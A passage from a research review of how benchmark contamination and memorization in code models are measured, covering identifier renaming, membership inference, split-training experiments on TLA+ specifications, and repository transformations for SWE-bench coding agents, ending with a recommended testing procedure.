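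De Koning and colleagues consider sensitivity to nesting a sign that the models rely on memorized forms of code. A simpler explanation is that nesting makes a function harder to follow. Nesting also changes much less of the text than renaming does. If the models had been retrieving fixes by their exact wording, renaming should have caused a larger drop. However, synonyms may preserve enough of the meaning for a model to recognise the code.

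The paper acknowledges that only functions containing an `else if` can undergo the change that nests one, so the estimated effect may partly reflect the kind of function and not the change itself. The analysis also allowed for combinations of up to three changes. With nine kinds of change, there are 129 possible single effects and combinations per model. If all were tested, about six would fall below the 5% threshold by chance.

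### Larger drops without a comparison

In *BloomAPR*, Ma, Shin and colleagues (2025) found much larger drops on Defects4J. They tested six language models in ChatRepair and CigaR, two systems that let a model revise its patches after seeing test results. They replaced function and variable names with either meaningless hash-based names or rephrased names that keep the meaning.

| Task | Bugs with a patch that passes the tests |
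|---|---|
| Original bugs | 53.9–83.0% |
| Hash-based names | 21.7–57.6% |
| Rephrased names | 28.1–55.8% |
| Same bug patterns in small new programs | 72.4–94.5% |
| Same root causes in other real projects | 2.9–23.1% |

Each range covers the different combinations of system and model, and the highest scores in two ranges may come from different combinations. Even so, the score of the combination that solved 83.0% of the original bugs must have dropped by at least 25 percentage points with hash-based names and 27 with rephrased names.

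If the rephrased names kept their meaning, lost meaning can explain part of the first drop but little of the second. The remaining explanations include memory, brittleness, and faults in the renaming, which would make some of the tasks harder or impossible. CodeCocoon's synonyms, combined with six other kinds of change, lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Claude by only a few points, so rephrasing alone need not cause such a large drop. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with SWE-bench Lite and found a similar pattern, but that benchmark is also built from public projects that predate most of the models. Without results on bugs that the systems are unlikely to have seen, we can't estimate how much of each drop comes from causes other than memory.

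The results on the other two tasks in the table are also inconclusive. High scores on small new programs suggest that the systems can apply a type of fix to code they haven't seen. But these programs fit in a single file, so they are easier than the originals. The low scores in other real projects may reflect unfamiliar code, greater difficulty or both.

### What would be unlikely without memory

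A researcher can use a hypothesis test to check for memorization. The null hypothesis is that the model hasn't memorized the fix. The researcher rejects it after observing an event that would be very improbable under that hypothesis.

One possible sign of memorization is a patch identical to the reference solution. In *Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, Kong, Cheng and Xie (2025) used prompts designed to make models recall text from their training data, and they report that over 78% of the corrected bugs had patches identical to the human-written fix. But for many bugs, a model is quite likely to write an identical patch even if it has never seen the fix. In `average_above`, most competent programmers would replace `len(values)` with `count`, which matches the reference solution exactly. A match is stronger evidence of memorization if the fix is long or contains an arbitrary choice,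 such as the wording of an error message. A researcher could estimate how often matches occur without memorization by counting identical patches on bugs that the model can't have seen.

A lower score after renaming is weak evidence of memorization, since brittleness alone can lower the score. It is better evidence if a model repeats an old fix after a change to the code has made that fix wrong. Le and colleagues used this idea when they counted cases where a model gave the old output for a new input.

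### The opposite prediction

Some researchers expect memorized code to be *less* sensitive to small changes. They work on membership inference, the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) assumes that a model keeps completing a training example the same way after a small edit, while its completions of other code vary more.

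The experiment gave five models additional training on two sets of known examples, 5,000 solutions from APPS and half of the 164 HumanEval solutions. Each model then completed solutions from their opening lines, once in the original form and once for each of 11 edited versions. Each edited version had one kind of change, such as an unused variable, a loop that never runs or a number added to a name. A classifier learned to distinguish training examples from unseen ones, based on how similar the completions were to the real solution and how much they varied. It learned from a fifth of the training examples and an equal number of unseen ones.

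For Code Llama 7B, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 on APPS and 0.97 on HumanEval. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen training example above a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking examples by perplexity, a measure based on negative log-likelihood, gave AUCs of only 0.58 and 0.48. These results are a reason not to rely on likelihood alone, though a short solution seen in five rounds of training differs from a popular library that may appear in the training data many times.

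A high AUC doesn't by itself show that the training examples were more stable, because a classifier can use a difference in either direction. But the most useful single measurement was the variation in similarity between completions, which fits the assumption that training examples are more stable. On APPS, the seen and unseen examples came from the benchmark's separate training and test sets, so other differences between these sets may also have helped the classifier. The random split of HumanEval avoids this problem.

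Both predictions can be right, for different transformations. Suppose a model recalls the fix for a seen bug with probability r₀ before the transformation and r₁ after it, and that a recalled fix always works. When it recalls nothing, it solves the original with probability a and the transformed version with probability a − b, where b is the loss from brittleness. The drop is b on unseen bugs and (r₀ − r₁)(1 − a) + (1 − r₁)b on seen ones. Subtracting gives:

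difference in differences = (r₀ − r₁)(1 − a) − r₁b

The first term is the drop caused by lost recall. The second is how much the remaining recall protects against brittleness. The next table uses constructed figures to show how the balance between them changes.

| | Original | After a light change | After a heavy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of recall on seen bugs | 50% | 48% | 10% |
| Score on unseen bugs | 40% | 35% | 25% |
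| Score on seen bugs | 70% | 66.2% | 32.5% |
| Drop on unseen bugs | | 5 points | 15 points |
| Drop on seen bugs | | 3.8 points | 37.5 points |

After the light change, the model recalls almost as many fixes as before, so its score falls less on the seen bugs than on the unseen ones. After the heavy change, it recalls far fewer, and most of the advantage from training disappears.

The membership experiment resembles the first case. It made one kind of edit at a time, and its models had recently been trained on the same examples five times. CodeCocoon made up to nine kinds of change at once, and its models had seen the bugs, if at all, among the vast amount of other text in their original training. These models' recall was probably easier to disrupt. But synonyms and small structural changes may not have been enough to disrupt it, and if they weren't, contamination would have made the drop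 on familiar bugs *smaller*.

The difference in differences also depends on how well the model solves bugs without recall. If it could solve 90% of the original bugs this way, instead of 40%, the heavy change would produce a difference in differences of only 2.5 points instead of 22.5. A strong model can therefore lose almost nothing when a transformation blocks its recall, even if it has memorized much of the benchmark.

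## Testing models whose training exposure is known

A bug's age and the likelihood a model assigns to a file are only rough guides to what the model saw in training. Researchers can control this exposure by training a model themselves on some tasks, leaving others out, and renaming identifiers in both groups. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) did this in *ALIAS* with specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system behaves over time. They also graded the same answers in two ways, which showed how much of an apparent memory effect came from the grader.

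### Renaming specifications

Engineers use TLA+ to look for design errors in systems where many processes run at once. A specification lists the system's variables, their starting values and the steps that may change them. In a specification of a clock, the variable `hr` starts at some number from 1 to 12, and each step adds 1 to it or resets it from 12 to 1. The author also writes properties the system should have, such as `hr` never leaving this range. A model checker called TLC then visits every state that a finite version of the system can reach and reports any violation. A configuration file lists, by name, the properties TLC should check.

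The tasks come from *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark from the same group. The model reads an English description of a system and writes a specification without seeing the human-written reference. The references are in public repositories, so a model may have trained on them.

Bisharat and colleagues replaced every author-chosen name with a random one of the same length. The length matters because TLA+ groups conditions by their starting column, so a longer name could change the meaning of a formula. Of 146 system specifications, 111 still parsed and passed TLC after renaming, and these became the test set.

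The descriptions needed more care because many identifiers are also ordinary words. Plain replacement turned "Lamport's Bakery algorithm" into "Lamport's Yodacz algorithm". The final rule always replaces names listed in the configuration file, but otherwise keeps lower-case words and module names. Of the 219 meaningful identifiers whose words appeared in the original descriptions, 91% still had their words there after renaming. A solver therefore lost little information, but a model could still recognise a famous algorithm such as Paxos, so some cues to a memorized specification remained.

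### How a correct answer can fail

One task, Barrier, describes processes that wait for one another. Each process starts in one state and moves to a second, and once all of them have moved, they return to the start together. The description mentions a type condition and a barrier property but gives no name for either. The configuration file requires both names:

```
SPECIFICATION Spec
INVARIANT TypeOK
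PROPERTY BarrierProperty
```

After renaming, it reads:

```
SPECIFICATION Spec
INVARIANT Octvcq
PROPERTY Bvwcdylhaazalut
```

TLC can only check a property that it can find by name. A model that has never seen the task might call the type condition `TypeOK`, because TLA+ authors usually do, and might guess `BarrierProperty` from the description, but it can't guess `Octvcq`. A correct answer to the renamed task therefore fails whether or not the model remembers the original.

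In 78 of the 111 tasks, the configuration file requires at least one name that the description leaves out. Claude Opus 4.8 made five attempts at each version of each task, with these results under the name-based grade:

| Tasks | Number | Original | Renamed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one required name hidden | 78 | 11.3% | 0.0% | 11.3 |
| Every required name stated | 33 | 68.5% | 61.2% | 7.3 |
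| All | 111 | 28.3% | 18.2% | 10.1 |

The tasks with hidden names account for 7.9 points of the 10.1-point overall drop, which has a 95% interval from 5.0 to 15.7. The drop on the other 33 tasks has an interval from −2.4 to 18.2, so it may be zero. In an ordinary renaming test, the overall drop would count as evidence of memorization. GPT-5 fell from 9.2% to 7.0% overall, and from 2.3% to zero on the tasks with hidden names.

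Some of the 11.3% score on the original tasks could still come from memory. A model needs the exact hidden names to pass, and only 77 of the 333 hidden names follow TLA+ conventions. The model may have guessed the rest or recalled them. The drop can't distinguish guessing from recall, because the score on the renamed tasks would be about zero in both cases.

Bisharat and colleagues also tried meaningful replacement names proposed by Claude Opus 4.8. On the 77 tasks where these worked, Claude scored 30.1% with the original names, 19.7% with random ones and 20.0% with meaningful ones. The two kinds of replacement were equivalent within a five-point margin, so the drop doesn't seem to come from random strings being hard to read. Meaningful names didn't help because the description doesn't include the new names, whether random or meaningful.

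A more direct test of memory also failed to explain the drop. Claude was given the first 40% of each published file, along with its repository and path, and asked to continue it. For 46 of the 111 files, the continuation shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the real text. Scores on these 46 tasks fell 8.7 points after renaming, while scores on the other 65 fell 11.1. Long matches are weak evidence of recall here, since Claude also produced them for 25 of the renamed copies, which existed nowhere online.

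### Grading by behaviour

The second grader ignores names. It pairs the variables and constants of the answer with those of the reference, trying up to 60 pairings when the names differ, and then runs TLC in both directions. The forward check tests whether the reference allows everything the answer allows, and whether the answer has the required properties as the reference defines them. A barrier at which no process ever moves could pass this check. The reverse check rejects it because the answer must allow everything the reference allows.

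This grader covers 90 of the 111 tasks. It accepted all 90 renamed references and rejected all 105 faulty specifications that Bisharat and colleagues made by small edits, such as changing a number or deleting a condition. The faulty specifications were fairly easy to reject, because the researchers kept only edits that changed the number of reachable states. They had no correct specifications structured differently from the references, so they could not measure how often the grader wrongly rejects such answers.

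Both graders marked the same answers from Claude Opus 4.8 on the 90 tasks:

| Grade | Original | Renamed | Drop (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 31.8% | 21.3% | 10.4 | 4.7 to 16.9 |
| By behaviour | 38.4% | 35.3% | 3.1 | −0.9 to 7.3 |

Grading by behaviour instead of by name removed about 70% of the drop. In the Barrier task, all five of Claude's renamed answers passed under the behavioural grader after failing under the name-based one. The score before renaming also rose, so the name-based grader had been marking correct answers wrong even without the renaming.

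GPT-5's drop was 2.4 points measured by name and 0.0 measured by behaviour, with an interval from −3.6 to 3.3 for the latter. But it solved only 10.9% of either version, so its score could not have fallen much.

The remaining 3.1 points for Claude depend on the behavioural grader being right. A few answers passed by name and failed by behaviour. Some of these were wrong and passed only because the name-based check uses the answer's own definitions, so an answer that defines `TypeOK` as `TRUE` passes. Others were probably right, for instance where the model wrote `TRUE` and `FALSE` for the reference's 1 and 0. If every such answer counts as correct, Claude's drop is 5.1 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 10.2. A small real effect is possible, but the experiment can't show whether it comes from memory.

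Another remedy is to put all the required names in the prompt. In *TLA+-Bench*, this raised the best model's score from 16% to 26%. But the names also reveal which properties to write, removing part of the task.

### Two copies trained on opposite halves

Even with a perfect grader, a drop in score after renaming can reflect both memorization and the difficulty of working with new names, which also lowers scores on tasks absent from the model's training data. To separate the two effects, Bisharat and colleagues randomly divided the 111 tasks into groups of 55 and 56 and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on each group. Both copies also trained on the same 292 other tasks from the benchmark. Each training example paired a description with its reference specification, and each copy went through its training examples three times.

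Each test task is then seen by one copy and unseen by the other. The seen and unseen groups contain the same tasks, so they can't differ in difficulty, project or age, as old and new Java bugs do. Any difference in general ability between the copies also largely cancels out, since each copy provides the seen results for one half of the tasks and the unseen results for the other. Without such a split, a difference-in-differences analysis can fail. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain scans, abandoned this method because two control models gave opposite results on whether the leaked images were easier or harder than the rest.

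The comparison has precedents in research that didn't involve renaming. Counterfactual memorization is usually defined as the average accuracy on an example among models trained with it, minus the average among models trained without it (restated in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, 2026). *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) estimated this with 400 small models per dataset, each trained on a random quarter of the examples. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) used difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, to track a model's memorization throughout training.

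Bisharat and colleagues apply it to renaming. Let c_s be the share of successful attempts at task s in its original form, and r_s the share in its renamed form. Then:

DiD = (1/n) × Σ [ (c_s − r_s) for the copy that saw s − (c_s − r_s) for the copy that did not ]

For Qwen, under the behaviour-based grade, renaming cost 4.9 points on unseen tasks, with an interval from 2.0 to 8.4. The difference in differences was 3.3, so the drop on seen tasks was:

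4.9 + 3.3 = 8.2 points

About 60% of the 8.2-point drop in correctness on seen tasks also occurs without exposure to the task. A researcher who had only the seen results would mistakenly attribute that part to memory too. The remaining 3.3 points have an interval from −0.2 to 7.3, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that memory contributed to the drop.

They repeated the experiment with Gemma 4 31B and published all four scores:

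| | Original | Renamed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that saw the task | 22.0% | 17.1% | 4.9 |
| Copy that did not | 14.0% | 12.7% | 1.3 |
| Difference | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

The bottom right figure is the difference in differences, with an interval from −0.9 to 8.2. It is close to Qwen's, but the two experiments used the same tasks and the same split, so they are not independent evidence. New names lowered Gemma's score much less, by 1.3 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 4.9. Claude's 3.1-point drop lies between the two models' drops on unseen tasks, so it is the size one might expect from a model with no memory of the benchmark.

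Under the name-based grade, the difference in differences is clearly above zero for both models, at 3.5 points for Qwen and 5.8 for Gemma. A copy that trained on a task has seen the task's hidden names and can reproduce them, which helps it pass the original task but not the renamed one. The name-based grade therefore makes memorization easier to detect, but partly because it rewards recalling names that a correct specification doesn't need.

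### What remains after renaming

The columns of the Gemma table show that training on a task raised the score on its original form by 8.0 points and on its renamed form by 4.4. For Qwen, the gains were 7.6 and 4.2 points, and the interval for the 4.2-point gain (1.1 to 7.8) excludes zero. In both models, more than half of the gain remained after renaming, so contamination can still inflate scores on a renamed benchmark.

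The likelihoods show the same thing with much less noise, since they don't depend on the model producing a correct answer. Bisharat and colleagues measured the average log-probability that each copy of Qwen gave to the tokens of the reference specification. Training on the task raised it by 0.34 with the original names and 0.18 with the new ones. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical token became about 40% more probable in the original version and 20% more probable in the renamed one. The difference in differences was 0.16, and it was positive on all 110 tasks they measured. Gemma's was 0.15, out of a gain of 0.33.

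Renaming therefore removed about half of the gain from training. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because neither copy could have learned the random names. On tokens outside the renamed identifiers, such as keywords and operators, the gain was 0.31 before renaming and fell by 0.07, less than a quarter. The copies had evidently learned the structure of the specifications, and most of that knowledge still applied when the names changed.

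Rewording has a similar weakness outside programming. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated ten models with five benchmarks of general knowledge, reading and mathematics, and tried 16 ways of rewriting the questions without changing their meaning. They measured resistance, the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after it trains on the originals. After light contamination, resistance on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, was 88.8% when synonyms replaced some of the words and 88.2% with no rewriting. No method was significantly better on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged.

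Heavier rewriting sometimes helped, but it also changed the test. With one combination of six changes, models that had never seen MMLU got the same result on the original and rewritten question only 69% of the time. This is also why Sun and colleagues object to judging a rewrite only by how much it lowers a model's score, without comparing a clean model's score.

### Limits of the exposure experiment

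Bisharat and colleagues trained their copies only lightly, on each task three times. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Guan and colleagues, by comparison, trained their small model on CRUXEval for 20 rounds. Exposure during a model's original training may also leave a stronger memory. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), a single copy of a mathematics test in the pretraining data pushed the loss below the irreducible error, the estimated lowest loss that training without the test could reach.

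In another respect, the exposure was stronger than usual, because each specification appeared next to the description that the test would later use, whereas a model that trains on public repositories normally trains on the file alone. When Bisharat and colleagues trained two more copies of Qwen on the raw files of the test tasks, exposure raised the score by only 2.7 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 5.8. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) similarly reports that code has an insignificant effect on later scores when it appears in training without its matching input or output. Exposure was still detectable from the likelihoods of the two Qwen copies, as the copy trained on a file assigned it the higher probability in 106 of 110 cases.

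This additional run also gives a second estimate of how much new names lower performance: 0.4 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 4.4, compared with 4.9 in the main experiment. Both used the same tasks and base model, and most of the same training data. The intervals overlap, so chance could explain the gap, but it suggests that the drop might vary considerably between training runs. Each copy came from a single run with one split, and the published intervals account only for the choice of tasks.

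Pass rates of only 7% to 23% limit the experiment further. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens, although the average reference was 1,457 tokens long, or 1,630 with the new names. On the 43 tasks where no answer reached the limit or broke off early, the new names lowered Qwen's score by 9.8 points, and the difference in differences was 7.4 points. Over all 90 tasks, the figures were 4.9 and 3.3. Multiplying each average by its number of tasks shows that the other 47 tasks contributed almost nothing to either total. Truncated answers therefore don't explain the drop, but they probably hid much of it, and the experiment depended on fewer than half of its tasks.

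"Unseen" tasks are those left out of a copy's added training. Qwen and Gemma may have been trained on some of the public specifications before that, in which case memorization would account for part of the performance drop on unseen tasks too. This effect is probably small, because open models solved at most 1% of the system tasks in *TLA+-Bench*.

### Renaming compared with scrambling

A researcher can also rule out exposure by writing new code. For *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) wrote 20 short functions after fixing the analysis plan and kept them private until the experiment was over. For comparison, the study also included 25 textbook functions that models had plausibly seen.

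The task was to improve decompiled code. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into C, but compilation usually discards the programmer's names, so the decompiler invents names like `param_1` and `iVar1`. A language model then replaces these with descriptive ones. Asjad wanted to know whether the model infers the names from the code or supplies whatever names such functions usually have.

The experiment changed the decompiler's names in two ways. Here is how they would affect a short Python loop:

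```python
total = 0
for value in values:
    total = total + value
return total
```

Consistent renaming shuffles the names once and applies the result everywhere:

```python
values = 0
for total in value:
    values = values + total
return values
```

The names are now misleading, but the program still adds up a list. Scrambling draws a new name separately for every occurrence:

```python
value = 0
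for total in total:
    values = value + values
return value
```

Data flow is the path of a value from where the program sets it to where the program uses it. A reader follows that path by looking for the same name. In the scrambled version, the running total has one name where it starts and another where the loop updates it. This breaks the path, and the program no longer computes a sum, so scrambling does not preserve semantics.

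Consistent renaming preserves everything a model needs to trace the code, so a drop in score needs explaining. Scrambling removes information that a model should need if it is working out the answer rather than recalling it, so an unchanged score is suspicious.

Asjad at first confused the two. The original version of the experiment renamed consistently, and a full draft of the paper drew conclusions about data flow from it. A count of the pairs of occurrences that had referred to the same value, and of the share that still had matching names, revealed the mistake. The loop above has seven such pairs. Consistent renaming preserves all seven, while scrambling preserves three. In Asjad's data, consistent renaming preserved 100% of pairs and scrambling preserved 28%, compared with about 32% expected from random matches alone.

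The main measure was the similarity between the model's names and the programmer's original ones. On the new functions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.309, compared with a chance level of 0.237, which Asjad obtained by matching its names with those of unrelated functions. Hand-written synonyms of the original names, which represent a good answer, scored about 0.43, so Claude's score was roughly a third of the way from chance to that level. The next table shows how much each kind of information contributed to Claude's score.

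| Information removed | Textbook functions | New functions |
|---|---|---|
| Type hints in the decompiler's names | −0.005 | +0.019 |
| Data flow | −0.003 | −0.020 |
| Both | −0.008 | −0.001 |

All six intervals include zero, as do the six for a second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. Asjad concludes that any contribution above 0.056 is unlikely, but smaller ones could have gone unnoticed.

Despite the paper's title, these results don't demonstrate memorization from exposure to the same task. The models can't have memorized the new functions, and scrambling made no detectable difference on those either. The models may rely on general habits, such as calling a loop counter `i`, and may also use the operations, which scrambling doesn't change. For example, a line that adds 1 inside a condition suggests the name `count`, whatever the variables are called. Asjad acknowledges this explanation and notes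 that testing it would require changing the operations while keeping the names.

Renaming lowered Qwen's score by several points in *ALIAS* but had no detectable effect on Asjad's models. In Asjad's task, the decompiler's names already carried little meaning, so replacing them removed little, and the models could choose their own names in the answer. Qwen had to write a whole specification, often with the random strings from the description, and a single error could make the specification fail. The effect of renaming on one task is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

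Asjad's grader initially scored the improved code about 20 points lower than the unimproved code on how well it worked, because the grader could not link functions that the model had renamed and it mishandled comments. The prompt had asked for both the new names and the comments. After repairs to the grader, the unimproved code passed 77 of 125 tests and the improved code passed 75.

### A procedure to copy

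Taken together, the two studies suggest the following procedure for a renaming test:

1. Grade answers by what they do. If the grader has to look up names, state all of them in the prompt. Try the grader on renamed reference solutions, on correct solutions with a different structure and on deliberately faulty ones.
2. Measure what the transformation removed. After consistent renaming, every pair of matching names should still match.
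3. Set an output limit that leaves room for the longest reference solution with its new names.
4. Choose a model that can solve a fair share of the tasks, and fix the number of tasks and attempts in advance. In Asjad's study, an effect with a p-value of 0.021 on 12 functions vanished when the sample grew to 25.
5. Divide the tasks at random into two halves and train one copy of the model on each, keeping all the other training data the same. Repeat this with new splits and random seeds. When Asjad reran an experiment on identical inputs, the smallest effect it could detect rose by 44%.
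6. Test both copies on both versions of every task. Publish all four average scores, along with the cost of new names, the difference in differences and the advantage that remains on renamed tasks. Calculate intervals by resampling tasks and compare them across training runs.
7. Apply the same transformation and grader to the model of interest. If it is closed, don't subtract another model's cost of new names from its drop, since Qwen's and Gemma's costs differed by a factor of almost four. Use held-out tasks to estimate the closed model's own cost.

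## Transforming whole repositories for coding agents

Most of the experiments so far gave a model the relevant code and asked about it directly. A coding agent, which is a language model that runs commands in a loop, has to find the code itself. It reads an issue (a report of a bug or a request for a change), searches a repository for the code responsible, edits that code and runs tests. It relies mainly on the names of folders, files and classes to find the code, so renaming them affects the search as well as the repair.

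The standard benchmark is SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its changes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened in 2024. Its repositories contain 764 Python files on average, according to *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025).

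Agents open very few of a repository's files. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 looked at a single file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved, and at three or fewer in 88.0%. If an issue mentions Django's `QuerySet` class, one search for that name leads to the right part of the project. But a model that remembers the fix may not need to search at all.

### Recall without the repository

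Liang and colleagues tested for this by giving ten models only the issue and the project's name, without the repository, and asking which file needed to change. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the reference solution. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model, and the average of the ten published scores.

| Tasks | o3 | Average of ten models |
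|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67.0% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63.5% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50.0% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 55% | 50.4% |

Some issues contain a file path or an import statement that reveals the answer. With those issues excluded, o3 still scored 70% on Verified and 50% on the newer issues.

The 17-point gap between Verified and newer issues from the same projects is consistent with recall of particular tasks. Clearer wording may account for some of it, because the engineers who screened Verified rejected vague issues. But the models also did much better on SWE-bench tasks outside Verified than on the newer issues. Changes to the projects may also contribute to the gap, since some of the newer issues concern files that were added or moved after the models' training.

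Liang and colleagues also conclude that the models favour the 12 projects in SWE-bench over equally popular ones. They base this on the gap between scores on SWE-bench Verified and scores on the other projects, which could come entirely from recall of Verified tasks. On newer issues, which allow a fairer comparison, the average scores are almost identical.

In a second test, they deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also appeared in the reference solution. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on the other projects. For GPT-4.1, it was low on all three sets, at 8.3%, 6.1% and 6.0%.

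The third test gave models the lines just before a change and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these passages may be short enough to guess, and there are no results on newer issues to show how often models guess correctly.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty grading. Engineers audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems with the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A correct solution that uses another name fails, as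 correct TLA+ specifications did in *ALIAS*. A model that has memorized the fix is more likely to use the right name.

The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. All three reproduced a fix or exact details of an issue for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for valid Django usernames and the line numbers of the change. OpenAI published examples but no overall rates, so its results don't show how much of the benchmark each model has memorized.

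The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that OpenAI might also have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *ExpertCrowd-SWE*).

### A staged test of recall

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* describes SchrodingerRepo, a tool that transforms whole repositories. Before using it, the researchers measured what the models already remembered about SWE-bench Verified. Human experts divided each issue into pieces, from the most general to the most specific. A model first saw only the task's ID and a few general pieces. The experts compared its answer with the hidden solution, looking for correct details that the prompt had not supplied, and then either revealed more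 of the issue or asked the model for more specific evidence. They placed each task in one of four categories:

- the model recalled nothing specific to the task;
- it named an affected file, class or function;
- it described the logic of the repair;
- it produced lines of the actual patch or details of the tests.

For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed some recall, and more than 18% reached the last category.

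The first figure probably includes some correct guesses, because a correct file name is enough to count as recall. The ten models in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* named the right file for about half of the issues in projects outside SWE-bench. Patch lines are harder to guess, so the 18% figure is better evidence of recall.

### How SchrodingerRepo changes a repository

SchrodingerRepo makes four kinds of change, which it calls levels:

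1. A language model rewords the issue, and a second model and a human engineer check that the meaning has stayed the same.
2. A translator replaces the names of the project's files, modules, classes, functions and module-level variables.
3. A script changes the order of the definitions within a file, using the topological sorting described earlier.
4. A language model rewrites the code around the fault without repairing it.

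Unlike the renaming tools described so far, Level 2 leaves the repository on disk unchanged. It collects the names that belong to the project, excluding those from Python and external libraries, splits them into words, and gives each word the same replacement everywhere. `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and other names containing `Query` also get `Ledger`. The translator applies these replacements to everything the agent reads, including the issue and any error messages, and reverses them in everything the agent writes. For example, if the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the computer searches for `QuerySet`, and the translator puts the new names into the results.

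Unlike ordinary renaming, this doesn't break hidden tests that call functions by their original names or code that looks up its own parts by name. Errors can instead come from the translator, which might miss a name that the agent's script assembles from pieces.

An agent may also use memorized names despite the translator, which reverses only the replacements that the agent has already seen in the session. If the translator passes other names through unchanged, an agent that types `QuerySet` from memory will still find the class. Researchers could count how often an agent types an original name it has never been shown. Such names would be direct evidence of memory, much like the old outputs that Le and colleagues counted.

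Levels 3 and 4 change the files themselves. To save computation, the researchers applied them only to files that the reference solution changes. They kept a transformed repository only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Human reviewers also checked 100 random examples from each level.

At the end of a run, SchrodingerRepo compares every changed file with its original version:

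submission = all differences between original file f and final file f, for every changed file f

The submission therefore includes the reordering and rewriting as well as the agent's repair. The official tests can still grade it because those transformations preserve behaviour.

### The drop on SWE-bench Verified

Four models attempted the tasks through mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets a model run shell commands. The researchers made three transformed versions of each task, using different random seeds, and averaged the results. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, and only with all four levels together.

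| Model | Original | All four levels | Drop (points) | Drop from new names alone | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 | 20.5 → 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 | 11.3 → 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 46.2 → 99.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | | 51.0 → 92.4 |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. For DeepSeek, it lowered the score as much as all four levels together. Rewording the issue made no difference to either GPT model and lowered DeepSeek's score by 2.0 points. Reordering lowered the three models' scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and rewriting lowered them by 1.2 to 2.8. These last two ranges may understate how much reordering and rewriting can lower scores, since the rest of each repository kept its original order and wording.

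Gemini's larger drop fits the idea that memory matters most on leaked tasks, but it could also be specific to that model. The recall test had already sorted the tasks by leakage, so it would be better to compare a single model's drop on tasks it recalled with its drop on tasks it did not.

The agents also worked much longer. With all four levels applied, they read 136% to 255% more text, measured in input tokens. The researchers sorted the additional actions by purpose and found that 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 83.6% of DeepSeek's were exploration, which includes listing folders, searching, reading and running small experiments. They interpret this as a result of losing familiar cues. But agents spend much of any run exploring, so readers would need to know exploration's share of the original actions to tell whether that share changed.

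One task from Django shows how much longer the search can become. Django generates a display method for certain fields, and a bug made this method overwrite one the user had written. In the original repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in the folder `django/db/models/` and soon found the faulty line. In the transformed repository, the method's name followed the pattern `render_%s_label`, and the file was inside `storage_engine/object_models/entries/`. The agent listed folders, searched the source and test files, and built a small reproduction of the bug. It eventually submitted the same patch, after 217 actions instead of 37. This is an extreme case, since the average number of actions roughly doubled at most. Runs stopped after 250 actions, so the agent would have failed if its search had been slightly longer.

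### A control with 19 solved tasks

To check whether the transformation itself makes tasks harder, the researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 held-out tasks from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. All the tasks date from after the model's release. The model scored 17.27% on both the original and the transformed versions, so the researchers conclude that the transformation does not make tasks intrinsically harder.

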